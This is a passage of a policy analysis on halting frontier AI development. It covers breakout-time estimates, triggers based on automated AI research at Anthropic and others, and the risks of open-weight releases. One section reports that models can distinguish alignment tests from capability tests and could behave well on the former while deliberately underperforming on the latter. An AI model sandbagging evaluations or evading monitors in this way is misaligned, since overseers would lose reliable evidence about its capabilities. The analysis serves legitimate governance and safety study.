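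The AI Futures Project's domestic proposals are closer to what a single government could do. The group is confident about slowing hard from roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some members think slowing hard now would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. All want to start trying out moderate measures immediately.

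### Deleting models that already exist

Of the five pauses, only the one modelled on the Iran deal would roll back the permitted level. Its author estimates that today's strongest models are already closer to the threshold than the margin allows, and is inclined to delete at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author thinks a halt that left GPT-6 in place could still work, but with less room for error.

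The proposal treats the permitted level and the limit on chips as substitutes. A pause that allowed GPT-6 might be about as safe as one that allowed only an older model and twice as many chips. The authority could also change either limit. It could order the deletion of the next most capable model if a more efficient training method leaked, or cut the number of chips that anyone may hold if somebody published an open-weight model above the permitted level.

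Deletion can't push the world back beyond the strongest open-weight model, which the author puts six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Under Gan's formula, deletion gains little time unless chips are frozen too. Suppose the threshold is 24 months of ordinary progress away, and deletion removes seven months of progress. A cheater whose stock of chips kept growing would recover the lost ground in about five months, and its larger stock would then speed up the remaining progress. It would reach the threshold in about 25.4 months, only about 1.4 months later than without deletion. With chips frozen, deletion would raise the breakout time from 52 to 58 months.

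Even these gains are probably overestimated, because researchers would remember how they built the deleted models and would still have their data. Inspectors would also struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy. Nobody could steal or misuse a deleted model, but companies would lose products that customers pay for, and a government with limited political capital would do better to focus on chips first.

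### Plan A's much later stop

In Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and then raise a shared ceiling on capability. Astral Codex Ten describes the aim as going as fast as possible without compromising on safety. The two countries pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, use those systems to work on alignment, and allow development towards superintelligence from 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. The pause comes at the top of Gan's scale, beyond the point where AI could improve itself, so the plan depends on inspection and physical control rather than on stopping well short of that point.

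The plan is intended to spread capability, which is a danger according to the argument against late halts. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that several companies in several countries should reach the permitted level of capability, because otherwise a few executives or one president would control it. Developers would publish their research but train and run their models in audited data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, guards would search everyone entering or leaving, and outside connections would be so slow that copying the weights would take decades.

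The designers think that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade. Under the square-root rule, 1.5 per cent of the chips gives about 12 per cent of the speed, so ten years in hiding equals about 15 months at full speed on a fixed stock of chips. A decade from the 2029 deal would end around the planned restart. The margin is thin if the secret project can use the published research of 2035, or if inspectors miss 5 per cent of the chips.

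A collapse of the deal would be even more dangerous. Kokotajlo expects that computing power could grow tenfold or a hundredfold during the agreement, which under the square-root rule would make research about three or ten times faster. He proposes destroying data centres built after the deal if it breaks down. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a government that has just decided to race would want to keep them. Gan's agreement clock raises a similar doubt, because the agreement in his main example would last only about a third as long as Plan A's five-year pause.

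The authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. When the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, some readers preferred its alternative, Plan S, which aims to gain more than 25 years. One of the authors replied that Plan S might even be better. Another reader suggested restricting the supply of chips while methods continued to improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

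### When each side is right

Waiting makes sense if the eventual pause will be short and the leader can protect its model weights. A pause of a few months gives followers little time to catch up, and a few developers can check on each other. Safety researchers must also be able to learn several times as much from stronger models as from weaker ones, and the means of stopping must be ready before they are needed. A country acting alone, with good security and a lead of about a year, might meet these conditions and should then save most of its lead for later.

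Stopping early is right if the halt has to last for years, because other developers will catch up and chips will accumulate unless someone limits them. The case for stopping early is stronger if many groups will hold the permitted models, if theft is likely, or if AI research speeds up as steeply as Gan assumes. It is weaker if the threshold is many years away, because the world would give up years of benefits to guard against a step that few could take.

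As of December 2026, the evidence favours stopping early if a halt is meant to last more than about a year. Security against governments is poor, Chinese groups are probably about seven months behind, and nobody has shown that safety researchers would learn several times as much from models beyond the Automated Coder. To leave a reasonable margin, a long halt probably has to start at least about a year before the Automated Coder and also limit chips. On the shortest estimates of the time left until the Automated Coder, that point has already passed.

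## Using automated AI research as the signal to stop

Stopping a year before the Automated Coder requires a way to tell when that point has come. Most proposals rely on measuring either the share of AI research that AI does or how much AI speeds that research up.

They choose this ability because a model that is good at AI research speeds up the development of a better one, unlike a model that is only good at hacking. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, 22 researchers, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, assess how strong this feedback loop could become. They estimate that if models reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

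### What each proposal would measure

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two thresholds on which 20 experts broadly agreed at a workshop. A company crosses the first when it would lose more productivity by switching off its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. It crosses the second when its agents could quickly, for example within a year, become able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would have to gain this ability with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than a hundred times the computing that leading developers use for training.

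Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and neither would work well as a trigger. Managers would have to guess whether they had crossed the first, because no company will lay off half its staff to test it. The second is a breakout time of about a year for a few people without special skills, so a skilled group would probably need less time.

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, gives a numerical trigger based on software progress. This is the rate at which better methods and data reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. Forethought's danger line is AI that makes this progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the computing needed had been halving every 12 months, it would then halve every four, falling to an eighth in a year.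 Forethought thinks a company would probably have to automate more than three quarters of its research tasks to reach that speed, and that progress could be much faster soon afterwards.

Forethought therefore puts the stop earlier, when the pace of software progress doubles. A company should pause if it makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI is a plausible cause. It may continue only if it can keep a foreign state from stealing its weights, prevent misaligned AI from corrupting the training of later models, and have an outside body approve its most important decisions. Forethought also allows an exception to its speed limit for a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less careful competitor. Since a sudden jump could take a company past a dangerous pace between measurements, the note adds a second trigger based on tests. A developer might give each new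 model ten research tasks and pause if the model can do five of them alone.

Anthropic's own threshold is similar, but the steps tied to it are different. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, restates the threshold from the July 2026 version of the company's safety policy. Anthropic meets it when capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, and it could do both without stopping any of its work.

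OpenAI set a much higher bar in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Its top level of self-improvement risk required either an AI better than human research scientists or several months in which each new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Two of the most recent proposals do not specify a numerical threshold. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that the government set thresholds for the kinds of automated research that carry severe risks. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety work, defences and wider use of existing AI. They hope a conditional rule could win over people who disagree about the future, since anyone who expects no acceleration should expect the rule never to apply.

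The 22 researchers add that nobody has yet defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect its start. They ask governments to consider making companies report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast algorithms are improving. Fist and colleagues would let companies disclose such figures voluntarily and reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents. Voluntary disclosure is a weak basis for a trigger, because a company could stop publishing its figures when they were needed to decide whether to stop.

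### Where the signals stand

The most detailed published figure for AI's share of research comes from Anthropic, which estimates that its model Claude "led" about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent.

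The share of research work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would be only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. METR's November estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is nearly twofold, so AI probably produces much of the gain by helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR the same, Infobae reports.

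Estimates of the speed-up from AI rose towards the twofold line during 2026. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put it at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's mid-July models carried little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the twofold line.

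According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in its main report that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

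Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. It based the decision on the models it expects to have and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one covers a single model and the later one covers the company's research as a whole.

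It is less clear whether Forethought's version of the same factor of two has been met. The acceleration METR found began around October 2025, so a company counting 18 months from then could not confirm the pause condition before April 2027. Forethought would also accept one year's progress in six months if AI were very likely the cause. METR's findings may already satisfy that, but they concern benchmark scores, not software progress compared with 2020–23, which Forethought's rule uses.

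None of these figures shows that the loop can sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. The 22 researchers, writing before METR's November findings, conclude from that work that productivity gains have not reached the level this requires, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

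Much less is public about the other companies, and METR's November report covers only Anthropic. OpenAI reports strong progress towards an automated AI researcher, which it wants to have by March 2028. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### How many months the signal leaves

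The events at Anthropic provide a worked example. Suppose governments had agreed to stop when any company's progress doubled in speed because of AI.

1. **The signal.** METR thinks Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the line by 15 July.
2. **The reporting delay.** Anthropic declared the line crossed on 10 November, nearly four months later.
3. **The decision delay.** The September sketch of a presidential emergency allows two to four weeks for a first deal with China, so a month is reasonable if negotiators have prepared.
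4. **The months left.** The halt would begin about five months after the signal. If the threshold was 24 months away in mid-July, 19 months would remain. If it was 12 months away, seven would remain.

The table applies the same five-month delay to later signals, using Gan's illustrative 18 months from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI.

| Signal | Months left when the condition is met | Months left when the halt begins |
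|---|---|---|
| Twofold speed-up, threshold two years away | 24 | 19 |
| Twofold speed-up, threshold one year away | 12 | 7 |
| Automated Coder | 18 | 13 |
| Halfway from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI | 2.9 | none |

As in the earlier tables, the lower two rows overstate the time left before a runaway, and a cheater with fewer chips than the leader would need more time than each row shows.

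A signal that triggers only after AI has taken over research comes too late. If the signal were set at the halfway mark, AI would still reach the top of the scale before the halt began. Under OpenAI's 2025 standard, a company would also have to wait several months to be sure that a speed-up is lasting. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before anyone could confirm the signal.

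If a government wants the halt to begin two years before the threshold, a five-month delay between the signal and the halt means the signal has to come 29 months before the threshold. Clymer and colleagues also think most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so that work has to begin even earlier. The delay could be shorter, since it took about four of the five months to establish that Anthropic had crossed the line. Forethought suggests that companies measure their software progress every two months. An outside evaluator with continuous access could probably save more time than faster diplomacy.

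But the evidence for a signal that comes early enough will be easy to dispute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included, and a company that wanted to keep going could cite that figure in good faith.

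The cause of a speed-up is also open to dispute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. People invented that technique, and such an invention can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop. METR likewise thinks that factors other than AI's help probably mattered more in late 2025. An ordinary discovery could therefore set off a signal based only on the speed of progress. Forethought proposes requiring a longer period of fast progress when the role of AI is uncertain, which makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay before the signal.

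### How the signal can mislead

Most of the measures come from the companies themselves, and some are poor. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the case it made in February about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. In October, employees told Anthropic in informal polls that its latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

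Code counts require generous assumptions, although they look more objective. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it. Anthropic's 26 per cent figure has a different weakness, which is that Claude graded work done by Claude.

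Human supervision is also hard to measure. Anthropic's scale separates AI-led work from full autonomy by whether people still supervise. The company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, but only about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. If supervision became a formality, the company's research could be close to full autonomy while its index still classed it as supervised.

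A model could manipulate tests of its own capabilities. In a November update in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor describe using AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model with that skill could behave well on alignment tests and deliberately do badly on capability tests. Forethought's ten-task test would then be unreliable, because it assumes that a model that doesn't pass is too weak to triple the pace of research. Measures of actual progress are harder to manipulate, because a model would have to hold back in its everyday work, which would slow the company's research.

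Outsiders also can't see the most important models. Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when METR includes three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but Fist and colleagues point out that neither state requires disclosures specific to automated research.

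Even when outsiders get access, they may not be able to publish what they find. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. The second reason is fair even if it suits the company, since capability spreads partly through published methods. A government could avoid the problem by having its own evaluators read the full evidence in confidence, but the public would have to trust them.

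Companies also have reasons not to cross a line. Anthropic did announce that it had crossed its own, which counts against the most cynical view. But the announcement did not oblige it to stop, and may have appealed to investors shortly before the company listed its shares. Twenty days later Amodei announced the delay to the next model's pretraining, and a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic is better at spotting misuse. He said that no safety or security incident had triggered the training delay. If crossing the line forced a company to halt, one with an estimate of 1.9 would have a strong reason not to raise it. Someone outside the company therefore needs to judge whether the trigger for a halt has been met.

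### The case that no trigger is needed

Sceptics expect research to run into limits before it can run away. If they are right, a trigger would only interrupt useful work.

The first limit is that ideas get harder to find. The 22 researchers examine it with a model of what happens once AI does all the research. They write the growth of software quality as

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where

- A is software quality, and a better A brings a proportionally larger AI workforce;
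- λ is how strongly extra research labour raises the rate of progress;
- β is how much harder progress becomes as software improves;
- c is a constant.

If the ratio λ/β, called r, is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, each takes longer and the acceleration fades. Earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

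This result is uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range for r extends well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The data also come from years in which computing grew very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on more chips. That would make the estimates too high for a period with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.

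Experiments also need chips. Limited evidence suggests that a runaway from software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers don't know whether experiments must grow this way, because small ones sometimes predict large-scale results well. The supply of internet text for training is also growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. AI can get around this shortage where it can check its own answers quickly, as in much of AI research, but less easily in a subject like biology. Training runs can last three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't easily shorten them. Developers can keep improving an existing model instead, but nobody knows how much they can gain that way.

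METR saw no sign that shortages of ideas, chips or data would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the work, and it has no confidence in the conclusion. Even so, its evidence is more direct than the older estimates, and it concerns the company where the acceleration is best documented. Forecasts have also been too low recently. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi.

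The sceptics' case is a good objection to triggers based on AI's share of the work. AI could lead 90 per cent of research without speeding up progress if the remaining tasks or a shortage of chips limited the pace. A halt would then give up benefits for no good reason. The objection is weaker against triggers based on speed, because a company stuck at 1.5 times the old pace would never set off a trigger set at double the old pace. Progress could still double and then level off. A government could limit the harm from such a false alarm by making the first halt short and extending it only if evaluators found that progress had still been accelerating.

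It therefore makes sense to treat shares of work and test results as a reason to prepare, by placing evaluators in the companies and negotiating the terms of a halt. A speed-up confirmed by outside evaluators should be the reason to stop. By that standard, a government that chose a twofold speed-up at one leading company would already have its signal, or be very close to it. A threefold speed-up would come later, when Forethought expects progress could soon be much faster still. With a five-month delay, the halt might then begin after the threshold had passed.

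## Deciding what to release openly before the threshold

A government that notices an acceleration too late can still order companies to stop training new models, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A treaty could lock away or delete closed models, so the best open-weight model sets the lowest level of AI capability to which a later halt could return the world. Each release of a stronger open-weight model permanently raises that level.

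In December 2026 the best open models are probably four to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. Letting open models improve along with the frontier adds little risk while the threshold is years away, but a great deal when it is months away. What a developer publishes also matters, because weights, training methods and safety findings differ greatly in how much they would help someone break a slowdown.

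### What each kind of release gives a defector

The weights help a recipient most, because they are the finished product of a training run and can be used without the chips, data or engineers that went into it. Özcan and colleagues point out that further training can bypass an open model's built-in safeguards, and that its developer can't repair copies it doesn't control. Running the model still takes chips. A few are enough to ask it for help with a weapon, but using it to build a better model takes far more, because that means running many copies and many experiments. Releasing the weights therefore raises the risk of misuse almost everywhere, but raises the risk of a runaway mainly where someone already has many chips.

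Publishing a method is more like handing out extra chips. If the method halves the computing needed for a given result, a secret project can do twice as much with its hidden chips. The project still has to train a model, which takes time and which inspectors could detect. Published methods are as hard to recall as released weights, and releasing both is worse than releasing either alone, because a new training technique can improve a model that people downloaded years before.

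Safety findings help a defector the least. For example, a study of how models deceive their supervisors doesn't make anybody's model much stronger. But techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, and a full description of monitoring software would help a defector evade it. It makes sense to publish safety work by default and withhold those details.

### Scrutiny, power and wider use

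METR's experience in 2026 shows how secrecy hinders risk assessment. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence how METR assessed the risk that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta would lose control of their models. METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make, then show that each question was obviously linked to it. It could ask whether a company's models reason in a form people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months only a handful of METR's staff could see all the answers. When they could finally talk to more of their colleagues, new considerations came up at once.

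Open weights avoid much of this, because anybody can examine the model without asking permission. Thousands of researchers studied BERT for years, for example, but their work also brought out more of what it could do. If a developer publishes a frontier model during a halt, outside researchers will learn more about how to make it safe, but they will also find abilities that the developer's tests missed.

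The second argument for openness is that it limits the power companies and governments have over models. A company can withdraw a hosted model or quietly change its behaviour, and a government can order it to do either, but nobody can do that to a downloaded copy. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says that open-weight models prevent concentration of power but that society needs strong defences against their misuse.

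*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the same point about privacy in criticizing Plan A, the proposed US–Chinese agreement. It objects that the plan would ban further advanced open-weight models, so people could use advanced AI only on computers that governments can monitor. By the critic's account, the plan would guarantee unrecorded use on only about one in a million of the chips that serve users. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work without the ban and with far more private use. That is a notable concession, because the plan's case against open weights is that covert projects could use them to start a runaway.

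Open release also has ordinary benefits. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect small research groups and individuals to find uses that companies would not, because their interests are broader. They cite smaller models that beat OpenAI's GPT-4 in niches such as finance, although GPT-4 was much better overall. Much of that value comes from models well behind the frontier, so a rule that holds back only the newest models would lose little of it.

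### Gan's result on publishing everything at once

It would seem that publishing capability research must speed up a race. Gan finds that under ideal conditions it would do the opposite.

In his model, N competing labs each choose how much of their computing to spend on capability research. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab. V is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative danger. A lab stops speeding up when V reaches a level that depends on what the lab gains from arriving a month earlier.

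1. **Racing.** The hurdle is V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate appears N times because each lab counts only its own share of the danger, one part in N, but gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner.
2. **A common rule.** If one rule sets the speed for all labs, nobody gains a head start and the industry counts all the danger. The hurdle falls to V = r.
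3. **Publishing everything at once.** All labs then work from one shared frontier. A lab can't get ahead, because its rivals have each finding the moment it does. Its research also moves the whole frontier, so its effect on everyone's danger and its effect on its own arrival date shrink in the same proportion. The hurdle is again V = r.

With three labs and Gan's inputs, the hurdle is 8.3 per cent a month for racing labs and 0.25 per cent under the common rule. Racing labs put half their computing into capability research and take Gan's usual 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Labs that publish everything behave as if they were under the common rule. They put 0.06 per cent of their computing into capability research and take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

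Those numbers are illustrative, like all of Gan's, but the reasoning is sound within its limits. He says real releases fall short of it because labs that publish with a delay keep a head start until they do, some research stays private, and published findings reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out.

The delay before publication may matter less than one would expect. On Gan's inputs, a lab six months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has about a 44 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent when all three are level. A one-month lead raises the chance to only about 35 per cent. Prompt publication, even if not instant, would therefore remove most of the reward for speed.

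Foreign rivals are a much bigger problem. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader has to keep at least 0.86 per cent of its computing on capability research to stay ahead of a weaker foreign follower. American labs that cut that share to 0.06 per cent would fall behind even if the follower learned nothing new from them, and they would be publishing everything it needed. The result also depends on the labs believing in the danger, because a lab that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely would have nothing to gain from getting there first but also no reason to wait.

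Chinese developers already publish many of their models, with no obvious sign that they have slowed down. But they publish after a delay and compete with American companies that publish far less, so their behaviour is weak evidence about Gan's ideal case.

### Total Research Transparency

Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, tries to get around the problem of foreign rivals by including them. In the scenario, the United States and China agree on Total Research Transparency, under which the public could see anything a company's researchers can see, such as training code and designs. Anyone could buy computing time in the same data centres and run experiments on the newest models, including further training. Nobody could access the weights directly, not even the companies' own researchers.

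In effect, the plan shares the methods and safety findings openly but keeps the weights closed. Its designers hope for an effect like the one in Gan's model, since a company would gain little from a breakthrough that its competitors would see at once. They give the example of models that reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers would regret a move to such models, but each company has a reason to work on them in case a competitor does. If everyone could see that nobody was working on them, that reason would largely disappear.

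Cotra defends full transparency mainly because it would make rules easier to write and enforce. Alignment is a young science, and nobody knows in advance which facts will matter, but with everything in the open, outside scientists wouldn't have to guess. Once they agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check whether a company was following it, and the rule wouldn't have to cover every edge case. Researchers at competing companies would be especially useful because they understand the work and have a strong incentive to report a rival. She also thinks transparency would make it much harder to train a hidden loyalty into a system that governments or armies rely on.

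She concedes that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to reveal most of their valuable secrets, and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. She expects a weaker arrangement that relies on outside auditors. Outside auditing is her job at METR, so if anything her argument goes against her professional interest.

The main objection is that any covert project could immediately use a published breakthrough. Plan A's designers admit this and say it could not be undone. On the plan's assumptions, ten years of covert work equal about 15 months of open work. If somebody published a method early in those ten years that saved as much computing as the transformer did, they would equal about 39 months. This overestimates the benefit to the covert project because it assumes that the gain applies as fully to small experiments as to large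 training runs. But even a gain half as large would remove much of the plan's margin.

The designers have two answers. First, they would steer companies towards improvements that are hard for others to copy, such as larger training runs and huge collections of practice tasks, and regulators could ban a dangerous line of research once they saw it. Second, they think secrecy would fail anyway. Their very rough guess is that 67 per cent of progress in methods would leak under full transparency, and 47 per cent if auditors filtered what left the data centres, because researchers would still go home remembering what they had learned. The figure would fall to about 14 per cent only if researchers lived on site and sent no messages out.

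If these guesses are right, filtering stops less than a third of the leaks, and the public can no longer see the research. That favours transparency under a working agreement, when inspectors have already found nearly all the chips. Without an agreement, anyone who wants to use the method can draw on a large share of the world's chips, so a government would be unwise to make its companies publish everything.

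### The case for restriction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium and model weights to instructions for a bioweapon, which anyone can use indefinitely once they are public. They want governments to track chips, companies to protect weights, and developers to block misuse of the models they host.

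They don't think companies can keep their model weights from a superpower. Closing every route for spies might take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They consider a public release worse than theft by a superpower because it would also give the weights to terrorists, who are far more likely than a superpower to build biological weapons. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

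The recommended protections against misuse include filters on questions and answers, identity checks on customers, and monitoring for suspicious use, all of which run on the developer's own computers. Some protected models have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around their safeguards before one succeeded. But these protections no longer apply once somebody has downloaded a model's weights.

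The evidence of actual misuse is weaker than the argument, and most of it concerns closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models for much of the work in a spying campaign that targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic could close the group's accounts, which it could not have done if the group had been running its own copy. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved no human attacker, but it showed what unreleased models could do to outside services. Open-weight models are only some months behind closed ones at hacking, so they may soon have similar skills.

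The evidence on biological weapons mostly concerns risks that developers can't rule out. In early 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to helping novices meaningfully with known biological threats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 industry safety report, which found that several leading developers had added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. This isn't proof that the models would help. But a developer can later lift restrictions on a hosted model if they turn out to be unnecessary, whereas it can't add any after publishing the weights.

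### The reply that society should adapt

Pilz and colleagues explain that restriction can only be temporary because better chips and algorithms lower the cost of reaching any given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

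The same improvements let more people match the previous best models and let the biggest spenders build better ones. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first at a few large companies and spread later. Before they spread, those companies can use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. Publishing the weights of those models shortens this period.

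In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that terrorists may get dangerous help from AI. But she argues that a ban on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, would work less and less well. Such an ability often moves from a world-class data centre to a good laptop chip in a couple of years, so enforcers would have to watch more and more people. She compares this to nuclear weapons that needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch everybody with a large enough plot of land. Rules aimed at the frontier, by contrast, can concentrate on the few largest systems.

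She would treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a period when everyone knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop broad vaccines, and power grid operators could fix their security. She supports delaying open release by months or years to lengthen the buffer.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution but gives society time to become more resilient. The two sides still disagree about how much freedom to give up for a longer delay, and whether defence can work at all in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

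Toner says her argument doesn't cover the risk of AI escaping human control. This matters for a halt because hospitals can stockpile masks against a pandemic, but nobody has an equivalent for a runaway in another country. A long halt also makes the frontier a fixed capability of the kind she describes, because both the permitted level and the threshold above it get cheaper to reach every year. Her objection to permanent bans aimed at AI misuse therefore applies to the halt too. In both cases the delay has to be used for something, and preventing a runaway requires progress on alignment.

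### A worked example

Suppose a developer publishes a model that is six months behind the frontier. In one case the frontier is two years of ordinary progress short of the threshold, and in the other it is six months short. Development stops on the day of the release, and a group that breaks the halt starts from the published model. Gan's square-root rule and his six-month doubling of chips give the time it needs as

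12 × log₂[1 + (2^(D/12) − 2^(−L/12)) / √c] months

where D is the frontier's distance from the threshold in months, L is how many months the published model is behind, and c is the group's chips as a share of the leader's. This is a calculation from Gan's assumptions, and it supposes that the group's chips grow as fast as everyone else's and that it knows the leader's methods.

| Group's chips | Released two years before the threshold | Released six months before |
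|---|---|---|
| As many as the leader | 25 months | 9 months |
| A tenth | 42 months | 20 months |
| A hundredth | 61 months | 36 months |

Even a well-equipped cheater still has two years of work to do after the early release, while a group with a tenth of the leader's chips needs less than two years after the late one. If chips stop accumulating on the day of the release, that group needs about 15 years in the early case and just over three in the late one.

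If the best open model would otherwise be eighteen months behind the frontier, the group with a tenth of the chips would need 44 months without the release instead of 42 in the early case, and 25 instead of 20 in the late case. The release therefore shortens breakout time by about two months if it happens two years before the threshold, and by about five months if it happens near the threshold, when breakout time is already much shorter.

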